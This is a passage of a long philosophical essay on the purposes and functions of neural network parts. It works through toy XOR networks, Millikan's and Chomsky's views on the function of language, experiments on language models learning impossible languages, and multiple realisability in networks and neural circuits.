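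The condition of random variation is harder to meet. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, but gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. Suppose the weight from h2 had started at +0.5. When both inputs are on, h2 would then raise the output from 2 to 2.5, although the right answer is 0. The slope of the loss is 1.25, so a step of size 1 takes the weight to −0.75. The unit's past effects can't explain this switch from adding to subtracting, because it had never subtracted before.

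The same is true of a new mutation, however, which has no proper function in the first animal that carries it. From the next step on, h2 does subtract, and training strengthens the connection because more subtraction lowers the loss. That seems enough for a purpose on an account like Garson's. The purpose explains why training kept and strengthened the connection, but not how the connection first came to subtract. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly objects to extending teleosemantics to explain how representation first arises, because the theory starts from selected mechanisms whose states other parts already use, and so presupposes the kind of organisation whose origin it would have to explain.

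Under Millikan's definition, a thing can also derive a function from the device that made it, if that device has a function of its own and normally performs it by making things of this sort. Developers use training programs to produce networks that perform some task, so a trained network as a whole plausibly has the purpose of performing that task, whether or not training counts as selection. It is much less clear that this purpose extends to single units, which the developers never had in mind.

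If gradient descent produced network A, the connection from h2 has a weight of −2 because subtracting twice the signal for "both on" removed the error. On the retention account, cancelling is therefore the connection's purpose. But as with the bend in the artery, the purpose doesn't explain everything. In a network that starts from random weights, the starting values decide which hidden unit comes to detect "both".

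Network A also has by-products. For example, it outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0.75, a case that never came up in training. The weights completely explain this output, but training didn't keep them because they produce it, so the output has no purpose. It could gain one if developers later trained the network to control a dimmer switch and this output turned out to be right. Training might then preserve the weights partly for that reason, much as snails might now keep the hollow in their shells because it protects their eggs.

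Structure left over from random initialisation is the most awkward case. For example, network A could have a third hidden unit, h3, that computes the same thing as h2. Only the weights from h2 and h3 to the output are trained, starting from −1 and +1.5. When both inputs are on, the output is 2 − 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The slope is 1.25 for both weights, so one step of size 1 lowers each by 1.25.

| | Weight from h2 | Weight from h3 | Output when both inputs are on |
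|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| After one step | −2.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| After deleting h3 | −2.25 | none | −0.25 |

After one step the network computes XOR perfectly and training stops. The weight from h3 is still positive only because it started at +1.5, so h3 still pushes the output up, which is the wrong direction, and h2 compensates by subtracting slightly too much. Pushing the output up is not h3's purpose, because training reduced h3's influence and never increased it. But the output now depends on h3, so it does have a causal role. Deleting it changes the output to −0.25 and raises the loss, which makes h3 look like a part the network has in order to get the right answer.

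Examining the finished weights more closely would not settle the question of purpose either. Millikan imagines scattered molecules forming, by chance, an exact double of a person. The double's heart would pump, but she holds that this would not be its proper function, because the heart has no history of selection. She compares such a heart to fool's gold. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which borrows ideas from teleosemantics for AI systems, describes a related result, that the double's states would have no content, as arguably a bad one. A double of the three-unit network could arise more easily, because a random number generator might happen to produce −2.25 and +0.25, or an engineer might type them in. Its units would have the same causal roles as the originals, but different purposes or none.

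Millikan answers that nothing as complex as a person has ever come about by accident, so in practice complex working parts are a reliable sign of the right history. That is reasonable for a whole language model, which nobody could get by drawing random numbers. The argument is less convincing for a single unit inside the model, as h3 shows. To find out what such a unit is for, a researcher would need copies of the weights from earlier in training, which developers often save. For h3, a copy from before the step would show the weight at +1.5, and the researcher could then see that training had since removed most of it.

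## Chomsky's objections to functional accounts of language and organisms

Researchers cannot directly examine the human capacity for language as it was earlier in its evolution, but its purpose may still seem obvious. People talk to communicate, so language is presumably for communication, and that purpose may also explain its structure.

The philosopher John Searle defended this view in 1972, in a long and largely admiring essay on Chomsky in The New York Review of Books. Chomsky had changed linguistics by asking what a speaker must know to produce and understand sentences nobody has said before. Much of his evidence came from ordinary sentences such as "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please." These look alike, but somebody pleases John in the first, while John does the pleasing in the second. Chomsky explained such facts by rules of sentence structure, which he thought came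 from innate features of the human mind and owed little to what people use sentences for.

Searle admired the rules but found this last claim eccentric. He thought language is for communicating much as the heart is for pumping blood. One could study the structure of either without considering its function, but he thought that would be "pointless and perverse". For example, the rules of English let people say "I like her cooking" instead of "I like it that she cooks in a certain way", which saves effort. The drawback is that the short sentence can also mean that the speaker likes the food, or even that he is glad somebody is cooking her. Searle thought this drawback was small because context usually makes the meaning clear.

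The comparison with the heart combines three claims: that the purpose of language is communication, that the structure of language suits this purpose, and that language has this structure because it suits the purpose. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third. Cummins's fallen slab, for example, is good for telling the time, but that isn't why it has its shape. Chomsky objects to all three, for different reasons.

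### Whether communication is the purpose of language

In *Rules and Representations* (1980), Chomsky gave several examples that are awkward for the claim that language is for communication. Millikan quotes them in her chapter of Antony and Hornstein's *Chomsky and His Critics* (2003). Someone alone in a study thinks about a problem in words and writes down the result. Someone else speaks up out of integrity, knowing that the audience will refuse to listen. Friends chat to stay on good terms and hardly care what they are saying. If all of this counts as communication, the word covers everything people do with language, and we learn very little from the claim that language is for communication. Otherwise, language has other uses, and we need a reason to call any one of them its purpose.

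Searle takes the first option, since he counts thinking in words as communicating with oneself. Chomsky, in his reply to Millikan in the same volume, says that almost all use of language is internal dialogue, which people can verify by observing themselves. He doesn't conclude that this is the purpose of language. He says he doesn't know what "the purpose" of the skeleton is either. It holds the body up, protects the organs and makes blood cells.

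These examples show that language has many uses, but it could still have been retained because of one of them. Millikan points out that people can use a hammer as a weapon, and that psychologists use the eye-blink reflex to demonstrate conditioning, but neither use is the purpose of the hammer or the reflex. Counting the uses of language doesn't help Searle either, because a purpose depends on history, and he admits that nobody knows how language evolved.

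Searle later gave up the idea that hearts have purposes of their own. In a 1992 passage that Dennett quotes in *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, Searle writes that the heart has only causal relations, and that we call some of them functions because we value them. If he is right, the comparison with the heart can't explain the structure of language, because the value people now place on communication did not create the rules of grammar.

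Millikan tries to supply the missing history. She starts with conventions, which she defines as patterns that people copy from each other and that persist because of precedent, not because they work better than the alternatives. They don't have to be regular. English speakers call the same object a spigot, a faucet or a tap, and all three are conventional. Many conventions coordinate what two people do. For example, a speaker who believes the shop is closed says "The shop is closed", and the hearer comes to believe it too. Hearers keep believing such sentences because this has often given them useful information, and speakers keep using them because hearers often believe them. The pattern can survive many lies and misunderstandings, provided it succeeds often enough. The pattern's function is to pass on information, because this effect keeps people copying it.

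The human language faculty, children's innate capacity to acquire a language, lets people learn and pass on these conventions. Millikan concludes that supporting communication is one of the faculty's primary functions. She predicts that a child who heard a normal range of English sentences, but never managed to coordinate with anyone through them, would develop no language at all.

Chomsky replies that Millikan's notion of function is more principled than any other he knows, but he asks what evidence supports the word "because". He imagines Gianni, who moves from Venice to Tokyo at twenty and for the next forty years encounters Italian only in journals. Gianni's Italian might be better at the end than when he arrived, though he never used it with anyone. Chomsky also mentions research by Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues on a few deaf children who developed what seemed to be normal language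 without relevant outside experience. These children did use their signs with other people, so their case doesn't refute Millikan's prediction. It is better evidence against her view that learning a language essentially means learning public conventions.

Millikan's theory has more trouble with rules that nobody seems to copy. In "His enemies are unlikely to eat the missionary", the word "his" can refer to the missionary, but in "He is unlikely to eat the missionary", "he" has to be someone else. English speakers know this without instruction, and Chomsky thinks it is no more a convention than the way the visual system develops. Millikan largely agrees. She compares the language faculty to a black-and-white photocopier, which reproduces the pattern on a page but not the colour of its ink, because that depends on the cartridge. If the faculty supplies some parts of grammar, they are like the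 colour of the copier's ink, and she doesn't count them as conventional.

So Millikan has a good explanation of why English still has the word "spigot", but not of the rule about "he", which is the sort of thing Chomsky most wants to explain. She also says that it doesn't matter to her argument whether the language faculty arose by accident or by natural selection, and that its central functions now involve communication "whatever its history". In that case she has shown only that the faculty has a causal role in communication, not that communication is its purpose.

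### Whether the structure of language suits communication

Chomsky's main example here is the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", which he discusses in the interview *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012). English speakers immediately understand it to mean that the eagles swim instinctively. It would make more sense to say that they fly instinctively, but the sentence can't mean that.

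If speakers attached "instinctively" to the nearest verb, they would choose "fly", which comes three words later, while "swim" comes four words later. Brackets around the phrases show why they don't:

[Instinctively,  swim]]

Starting from "instinctively", we go inside one more pair of brackets to reach "swim" and three more to reach "fly". Speakers choose the verb that is closest in this structural sense. Finding the nearest word is an easy computation, and Chomsky calls finding the structurally most prominent verb a much harder one. Yet he says that languages only ever use the harder one in such cases. He infers that the system that builds sentences in the mind has no access to word order. Word order would be added later, when people turn a sentence into speech or signs, a stage he calls externalisation.

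He also mentions studies in which researchers taught people invented languages with rules based on word order, such as negating a sentence by doing something to its third word. People can work out such rules, but apparently without activating the standard language areas of the brain, as though they were solving a puzzle. When Katz asks whether this convinces him, Chomsky says that it is evidence but one would want more.

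The eagles example is a good argument that languages don't simply use the rule that is easiest to apply to a string of words, but a weaker one that their structure doesn't suit communication. Suppose English attached an adverb to the nearest verb. In "Instinctively, eagles swim," the adverb would describe swimming, but if a speaker added "that fly" to make clear which eagles she meant, it would describe flying instead. The actual rule helps her communicate because she can describe the eagles in as much detail as she likes without changing what she says about them.

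Chomsky's other examples are harder to answer this way. "Visiting relatives can be a nuisance" may be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical and means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell, but most people can't understand it on first reading. Some thoughts can't be put into the obvious words. If people wondered whether the mechanics fixed the cars, we can more or less ask "How many cars did they wonder if the mechanics fixed?" But we can't ask "How many mechanics did they wonder if fixed the cars?", though the question makes sense. Chomsky attributes these results to the simplest rules, applied without exceptions. He claims that in every known case where efficient computation conflicts with efficient communication, computation takes priority.

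Searle's point about context resolves the example of the visiting relatives, but not that of the mechanics. A rule that prevents people from asking a sensible question has no obvious benefit for communication. Still, a part can have a purpose and be badly designed for it in some respects. People sometimes choke because food and air share a passage in the throat, but nobody concludes that the throat isn't for swallowing. The mechanics example shows that communication doesn't explain one particular rule. Purposes often fail to explain details, such as which way the heart's main artery bends.

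Chomsky himself describes a case in which hearers' needs may have affected grammar. We say "Who did you see?" and not "You did see who?" He says that every language that moves question words in this way moves them towards the beginning of the sentence. The likely reason is that the hearer then knows from the start that a question is coming. Searle's essay includes a different kind of example, which comes from Chomsky's critics. "John called Mary a Republican and then SHE insulted HIM", with the pronouns stressed, is acceptable only if the people talking regard "Republican" as an insult. This suggests that linguists can't always separate form from meaning, but it doesn't show that communication explains the form.

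### Whether a good fit would explain the structure

Even if language suited communication perfectly, that might not be why it has its structure. Chomsky gives the example of dividing cells, which form spheres rather than cubes because of a law of physics, not mutation and natural selection. Being round may well help a cell, but the cell would be round even if it didn't.

Chomsky thinks physical law limits what natural selection can do throughout biology, and perhaps in language too. Dennett's *Chomsky Contra Darwin* quotes several of his statements on this. In 1972 Chomsky wrote that there may be few or no physically possible alternatives to human grammar for an organism otherwise like us. If so, asking why evolution chose this kind of grammar would be "beside the point". He also wrote that we can safely credit natural selection with the innate structures of language only if we realise this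 just means they have some natural explanation. In 1988 he suggested that a mutation gave rise to "discrete infinity", the ability to build endlessly many sentences from separate units, possibly because of physical mechanisms not yet known.

Chomsky still accepts natural selection. When Katz suggests that explaining the mind by mutation and selection is a truism, Chomsky answers that truisms are true, and that our ability to do arithmetic might have arisen this way. He objects to treating selection as the whole explanation, because physics and the development of the organism also matter. For example, an intricate series of chemical interactions turns an embryo into a chicken rather than a mouse, and biologists have to study those interactions to find out how it happens.

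The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom replied in 1990 that language is no different from other complex abilities such as echolocation, and that only natural selection can explain how such abilities arise. Gould had suggested that language was a by-product of the brain's growth, like the spandrels of St Mark's. Dennett argues that even if the brain first grew large for unrelated reasons, language could still be an adaptation, because later selection would have had to turn the by-product into a working language faculty, just as it had to turn a forelimb into a bird's wing.

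Dennett also shares the view that any timeless laws of form could affect organisms only through some process of selection. That seems too strong, since surface tension would make a drop of liquid round even if it were the only drop that ever existed. But his argument about later selection is good if the innate part of language is complicated, because nobody has described a physical law that would directly produce dozens of specialised rules that work well together.

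The disagreement therefore depends on how much there is to explain. The lock with 23 letter wheels would practically never open unless each wheel stopped at the right letter. A lock with a single wheel would open at random in 26 seconds on average, so we wouldn't need selection to explain how it opened. When Pinker and Bloom were writing, linguists usually described the language faculty as a system of many interacting parts, like the large lock. In the 2012 interview, Chomsky describes something closer to the single wheel. He proposes that within perhaps the last hundred thousand years, one person's brain was rewired in a way that made a new kind of thought possible. This person had nobody to talk to, so there was no point in connecting the change to speech until many people had inherited it.

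To support this order of events, Chomsky points out that chicks of some songbird species learn their song long before they can sing it. Human infants likewise understand much more than they can say. These cases show that an internal system can exist before an individual can express it, but abilities need not develop in an individual in the order they evolved in its species.

Chomsky's story about one rewired brain also gives language a purpose, though he doesn't mention it. He doesn't explain why the change spread. If it spread because people who could think in the new way did better, then natural selection kept it because it helped them think, and thought is its purpose. Searle would then be right that language has a purpose, but wrong that its original purpose was communication.

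Chomsky's own recent linguistics may also contain a kind of functional explanation. Since the 1990s he has worked on minimalism, a programme that tries to use only the concepts any theory of grammar needs. As Antony and Hornstein explain, every sentence pairs a sound with a meaning, so a minimalist theory keeps one representation for each and drops two other levels of structure that earlier theories used. The rules connecting the two representations follow principles of least effort. For example, words and phrases move only as a last resort, and then as short a distance as possible. The linguist Samuel Epstein has argued that minimalism thereby explains the structure of syntax by how syntax serves the systems that handle sound and meaning.

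Epstein's point is fair, but the function in question is a causal role. Syntax contributes to a person's capacity to connect sounds with meanings, and linguists can analyse this capacity as Cummins would, without asking how it evolved. They don't have to mention communication either, because even people who talk only to themselves need this capacity. Chomsky could accept this and still reject Searle's comparison with the heart.

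### Predicting behaviour without explaining it

Chomsky separately objects to people who ignore purposes and simply try to match a system's behaviour. In the 2012 interview he imagines replacing a university's physics department with a computer. Somebody records endless videotapes of what happens outside a window, feeds them into the fastest machine available, and uses statistics to predict what will happen next. Chomsky says the predictions would be much better than physicists could make, but the machine wouldn't give anyone the kind of understanding that physicists want.

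Chomsky thinks much statistical work on language approximates data without explaining it. With enough data, a program can approximate every article in the Wall Street Journal's archives, and the researchers will have learned nothing about the language. Galileo, by contrast, studied balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist, and left out nearly everything that happens in the real world. His results were useless for predicting what goes on outside a window, but they helped explain why things fall as they do.

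A large amount of data can also mislead people who don't know what to look for. Chomsky describes an experiment from around 1640 in which somebody weighed dried earth, planted a willow branch in it, and gave it only water. When the tree had grown, the earth weighed as much as before, so the experimenter concluded that water can turn into wood. The measurements were accurate, but nobody yet knew that plants take in carbon dioxide from the air. Growing a thousand more willows in the same way would have seemed to support the same wrong conclusion.

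Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had already answered criticisms of this kind. According to Katz, he argued that the standard for progress in the new AI is not so different from the standard in other sciences. He has a point, since physicists also test their theories by making predictions. But equally accurate predictions can differ in what they explain. Someone with a century of harbour records can predict the next high tide about as well as an astronomer, but only the astronomer can work out how high the tide would be if the moon were twice as far away.

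When Katz suggests that probability theory could connect noisy data to a rich set of internal rules, Chomsky replies that this is fine if it is useful, but asks what the researcher is using it for. An infant hears a confusing mass of noise and immediately picks out the parts related to language. He thinks it can't be doing this by statistics alone, because an ape can do roughly the same statistical analysis and never learns a language. The comparison suggests that infants have something apes lack, but it doesn't show whether this is a set of rules for language or a more powerful way of learning in general.

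The machine in the thought experiment resembles today's language models, which learn by predicting text. If Chomsky is right, the accuracy of their predictions does not by itself explain anything about English. That seems correct, but it applies only to their input-output function. A machine that predicted events outside a window well enough might have something equivalent to the law of gravity in its weights, and a researcher who found it there would have learned some physics. Chomsky's argument gives no reason to think this is impossible, though it does mean that the researcher would have to examine the weights.

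### What Chomsky accepts

Chomsky thinks researchers should begin by asking what task a system performs, so he does not oppose every kind of functional analysis. Here he follows Marr and the neuroscientist Randy Gallistel, who studies how insects navigate. An ant that walks three metres east and four metres north can return to its nest by heading straight back for five metres, though it has never taken that route. It must therefore keep a running record of how far it has gone in each direction.

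Knowing this, a neuroscientist can look for something in the ant that stores such quantities and updates them. In Katz's interview, Chomsky explains Gallistel's view that any computing system needs units that can read, write and find stored information. Most neuroscientists look instead for connections between neurons that grow stronger with experience. Chomsky compares this to looking under the wrong lamp post. If the brain contains units of the kind Gallistel describes, no amount of data about connection strength will reveal them. Chomsky admits that few neuroscientists share this view.

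Starting from the task in this way doesn't require a claim about purpose. The ant's ability to find its nest is a capacity, and the stored distances have a causal role in it whether or not natural selection favoured them. Chomsky doesn't expect this method to suit every organ, since he sees no reason to think that a lung computes anything. But he recommends that biologists first study any system in its normal state. A biologist studying digestion, for example, should ignore stomach flu at first and ask about its effects later.

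He also thinks Marr's three levels don't fit everything in the mind. They suit vision, in which the brain processes an incoming image, but not what he calls a system of knowledge, such as a person's knowledge of arithmetic. A short list of axioms and rules of inference determines the answer to every sum. We can ask what these rules are (Marr's computational level) and what in the brain realises them (his implementation level). But Chomsky says it is a mistake to ask what algorithm the rules follow, because they aren't a process. Using the rules is a process, which people can carry out in many ways.

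Chomsky's example of using knowledge of arithmetic is a method he learned in kindergarten for adding 7 and 6. You see how much of the 6 it takes to get from 7 to 10, and then add what is left to 10. In the printed interview he says that this leaves 4 and that the answer is 14. The slip illustrates his point, because the calculation went wrong but his knowledge of arithmetic did not change, and he surely knows that 7 and 6 make 13. He thinks language works this way too. A speaker has a system that determines the sound and meaning of endlessly many sentences, and speaking or listening is a process that uses it.

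The distinction between knowing something and using it is sound, but it makes claims about the knowledge hard to test. Katz asks how anyone could get from a set of axioms to neurons without an algorithm in between. Chomsky answers that watching people use the system may provide useful clues, but that a higher intelligence could study its physical basis directly. He doesn't say what such an intelligence would look for. If two sets of rules allow exactly the same sentences with the same meanings, but only one is in the speaker's head, some fact about the brain must make the difference. The steps a speaker goes through would be an obvious place to find it. Searle complained in 1972 that Chomsky had never said clearly in what sense speakers know the rules that linguists write down, and Chomsky's answer to Katz forty years later still leaves this open.

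Network A, the small network from the beginning, has no list of rules for XOR separate from the process of computing it. It has only its weights, which do nothing except take part in that process. We can say that the network computes XOR without mentioning any steps, but we need the steps to explain what its weights have to do with XOR. In a network like this, the algorithmic level connects the task to the structure.

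### Whether language models learn impossible languages

Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages as readily as possible ones, a claim that experiments can test. An impossible language might, for example, make a sentence negative by changing its third word. No human language does this, and Chomsky thinks that children couldn't learn such a language in the normal way. If the claim about models is true, a model's success with English doesn't help explain why human languages are the way they are, because the model would have done just as well with an impossible language.

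Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text to create a range of impossible languages, then trained copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on either ordinary English or one of the altered versions. At one extreme, the words of each sentence were in random order. Other versions looked more like English but had rules that depend on counting, such as putting the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural a fixed number of words after the verb.

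The researchers measured how well each model learned by its perplexity, which reflects its uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing at random among 20 equally likely words. Models trained on possible languages reached lower perplexities in fewer training steps. In another experiment, those models assigned lower probabilities to ungrammatical sentences than models that had to learn counting rules did. Kallini and colleagues concluded that their results strongly challenge Chomsky's claim.

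The results for random word order are less impressive than they look. If a language has only one sentence, "Dogs often chase cats", a model that has learned it predicts every word with certainty once it knows a sentence is starting, so its perplexity is 1. If the words are shuffled at random each time, a perfect learner has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the first word, 1 in 3 for the second and 1 in 2 for the third, and can be certain of the last. The probability of the whole sentence is then 1/24, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 24, or about 2.2. No learner could do better, whatever its biases. If the words always came in reverse order instead, a perfect learner's perplexity would again be 1.

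Reversed sentences and counting rules are a fairer test than random shuffling, because a learner that has worked out the rule can predict the text as well as ordinary English. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies to the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had written that experiments with impossible languages show that models have biases in line with human language. It objects that supporters of language models have relied too much on the random shuffles, which were the hardest of the impossible languages to learn, while models in several studies learned other impossible languages easily. It argues that a single impossible language that a model learns easily is enough to show that the model doesn't learn as people do.

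This is a demanding standard, since a model could share some human biases without sharing all of them. But two other studies suggest that the problem goes beyond a few exceptions. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the experiment to languages from several families. It tested whether models learn each real language better than altered versions of that language, and whether they learn all real languages better than all impossible ones. The models mostly passed the first test but failed the second. A human child can learn any real language, so a model that distinguished possible from impossible languages as humans do should pass both.

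*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found even less of a boundary between possible and impossible languages. It used the same method with more languages and more kinds of alteration. It compared the lowest perplexity each model reached and the area under its perplexity curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. Each altered language scored close to the language it came from, and some models even did clearly better on the impossible version. The paper concludes that the earlier result for English doesn't generalise.

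These studies suggest that Chomsky overstated his case but was closer to the truth than the first experiment implied. GPT-2 doesn't learn everything equally well, since it has trouble with some counting rules in English. But the difference between what it learns easily and what it learns with difficulty doesn't match the distinction between possible and impossible human languages. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and a larger model or a different architecture might have different biases. Greater size alone may not help Chomsky's opponents, because a more powerful model might also learn the impossible languages more easily.

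Some researchers want to use language models to study which languages are possible for humans and which are impossible. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) points out that experiments on people can't easily settle this, because adults who learn an invented language are influenced by the ones they already speak, and raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical. The paper proposes training models on pairs of languages, one possible and one impossible, that differ in a single respect. If the models reliably learn the possible language better, researchers could gradually start using them as evidence about languages not yet known to be possible or impossible.

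The proposal is reasonable, but it depends on first showing that models get the known cases right. So far they get some alterations of some languages right and not others. Until it's known why, a model's difficulty with an unfamiliar language could come from a bias it shares with children or from a peculiarity of its architecture, and researchers can't tell which from its perplexity alone.

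## One function, many structures

Two language models can predict a text equally well and still work differently inside. This is an example of multiple realisability, the possibility that different structures can carry out the same function. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against "brain-state theorists", who held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of neural state. On their view, pain might be a certain pattern of firing in certain cells. Putnam pointed out that a great variety of animals seem to feel pain, and an octopus's nervous system is unlikely ever to be in the same physical state as a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* extends the list of things that might feel pain to extraterrestrials made of green slime and suitably programmed computers.

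In 1974 Jerry Fodor made a similar point about other sciences. Economics has laws about payment, but people have paid with banknotes, cheques and strings of shells, which have no interesting physical property in common.

If Putnam and Fodor are right, a system's function does not necessarily determine its structure. For example, an artificial pump can circulate blood as a heart does, so Hempel could not deduce the presence of a heart from the fact that blood circulates.

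The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro write in their blog post *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* that evidence for multiple realisability is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed. One difficulty is that two things may share a function only when we describe it loosely. A fly's eye and a person's eye both see, but the fly's eye picks out less detail and follows faster movement, so their input-output functions differ. Two structures may also differ only in ways that don't matter, as with a red pump and a blue pump that move water by the same means.

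The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists several other doubters, including William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale. They argued in 1999 that philosophers make minds seem multiply realizable by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. An octopus and a person can both be hungry if hunger is described coarsely, but their brains may also have something in common if they are described just as coarsely.

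These objections show that we need a detailed description of a function before we can say that two systems share it, and we can give such a description for a small neural network.

### Two networks that compute XOR

Call this network B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

When the inputs are equal, both differences are 0, so y is 0. When only x1 is on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. When only x2 is on, the two units swap values. Network B therefore gives the same outputs as network A, which computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2h2.

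| x1 | x2 | h1 in A | h2 in A | h1 in B | h2 in B | y in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks have the same architecture, but their units have different causal roles. In A, h2 detects when both inputs are on, and no unit in B does this. One of B's units detects when only x1 is on, and the other detects when only x2 is on. When only one input is on, B's hidden values therefore show which one it is, while A's don't. But B's hidden values are the same whether both inputs are on or both are off.

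The outputs differ when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1. When both are 0.5, h1 in A is 1 and h2 is 0, so A gives 1, while B gives 0 because the inputs are equal. If we plot x1 and x2 as a point in a square with sides of length 1, the gap between the two outputs is twice the distance from the point to the nearest edge, so it is 1 in the centre and 0 along the edges. Someone who varied one input while keeping the other at 0 or 1 would therefore never find a difference between the networks.

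Whether A and B have the same function depends on which inputs count. A staircase lamp with two ordinary switches allows only four inputs, and the networks compute the same function on all four, so they are a real case of multiple realisability. If the switches are dimmers, the networks compute different functions, and Polger and Shapiro's objection applies. Two large networks that agree on every tested input may still differ on untested ones, as A and B do with dimmers.

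Both networks have a loss of 0 on the four training examples. The task therefore can't explain why a particular training run ended with A's weights and not B's.

### From the full function back to the weights

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different weights. If we swap h1 and h2 in network A, along with the weights attached to them, the output stays the same. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and all of them give the same function. We can also rescale a unit. If we triple h2, making it ReLU(3x1 + 3x2 − 3), and change its output weight from −2 to −2/3, the network's output stays the same. Any positive factor would work, since multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

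For many networks, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function. Charles Fefferman proved a similar result in 1994 for networks that use a smooth S-shaped curve, tanh, in place of ReLU. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Körding proved that someone who can only choose inputs and observe outputs can often recover a ReLU network's architecture and weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

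Network A shows how this is possible. If we hold x2 at 0 and raise x1 from −1 to 2, the output stays at 0 until x1 reaches 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x1 reaches 1, and then falls with a slope of −1. The output has a crease wherever a hidden unit switches on, so two creases mean there are two units. If we hold x2 at 1 instead, both creases come 1 earlier, so they must lie along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. This gives us the weights and biases of h1 and h2. The slope changes by +1 at the first crease and by −2 at the second, which are the units' output weights.

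Recovering the weights of a deeper network takes more work. A unit in the first hidden layer makes a straight crease, but a later unit's crease bends where it crosses an earlier unit's. The size of the bend reveals the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm searches along random lines for creases, then follows the creases to where they cross.

They tested it on small networks, some trained to recognise handwritten digits and others to memorise a thousand random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, apart from a small fraction of the weights.

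The theorem requires every unit to connect to all the units in the next layer, the outsider to see exact outputs (a little added noise makes the method fail), and the creases of connected units to cross. It also excludes certain networks, which randomly chosen weights would almost never produce.

Network B and several of the small networks in earlier sections are special in this way. Both of B's units switch along the line x1 = x2, so the algorithm would find one crease and count one unit. The network with a duplicate unit, h3, has output weights of −2.25 and +0.25 for two identical units. Weights of −5 and +3 would give the same output for every input, because only their sum matters. In the version of A with an extra layer, u and v never receive a negative total, so they make no creases of their own and an outsider can't detect them. In one fairly ordinary kind of exception, a later unit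 is on only when an earlier one is off, so slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on any output.

These results limit what multiple realisability means for ReLU networks. Many different structures can perform a task such as XOR on four inputs, but networks that compute the same complete input-output function often differ only in the order of their neurons and the scaling of their weights. The complete function includes outputs for inputs outside the task, such as A's output when both inputs are 0.5, and the algorithm relies on those outputs.

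Even when a network's function determines its weights, the function doesn't explain why the network has them, just as photosynthesis doesn't explain why a plant has chlorophyll. Recovering the weights only gives an outsider the numbers that the developers already had. Explaining how the network carries out its task still requires analysing what its units contribute.

### A rhythm with many possible settings

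Biologists rarely know a system's complete input-output function. They usually ask whether two systems behave alike within some tolerance, and more structures can meet that looser standard. The pyloric rhythm of crabs and lobsters is a much-studied case. In this rhythm, the neurons that control part of the stomach fire in bursts in a regular order. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported that a model of this circuit could produce very similar rhythms with widely different parameters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses a version of the model with three cells and seven inhibitory synapses, through which one cell suppresses another. The parameters include the strength of each synapse and of the electrical currents in each cell.

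Polger and Shapiro would want to know how similar the rhythms were. This matters because circuits can meet the criteria for a pyloric rhythm and still differ in the order in which their cells start and stop firing. A later study with another model of the circuit, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found eight different orders in its first collection of such circuits. For a second collection, the researchers also required similar timing, and all the circuits had the same order. Even so, seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

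This is a good reply to the objection, because the parameters still varied when the function was described much more closely. But the pyloric parameters may depend on each other, as the output weights do in the network with a duplicate unit, where either weight can be any number but the two have to add up to −2. The study had too few circuits to find out. One could also object that all these circuits have the same cells and synapses and differ only in their settings, so they are the same kind of circuit, just as two radios with different volume and tone settings are the same kind of radio.

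### One picture, two kinds of organisation

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference. The study started with networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose the ones she liked from a set of 15, and the site made slightly altered versions of them. Each picture was generated by a small network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and output its colour, so the picture showed the network's whole input-output function, at least at the pixels.

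One of these pictures is a skull. The researchers rewrote its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull. The copy looks identical to the original.

Every hidden unit also has an activation for every pixel, so the researchers could draw each unit as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the two halves match only in the output. The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, varying some weights changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, but the picture was still a skull. In the trained network, changing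 a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the bred apple network only swings the stem from side to side.

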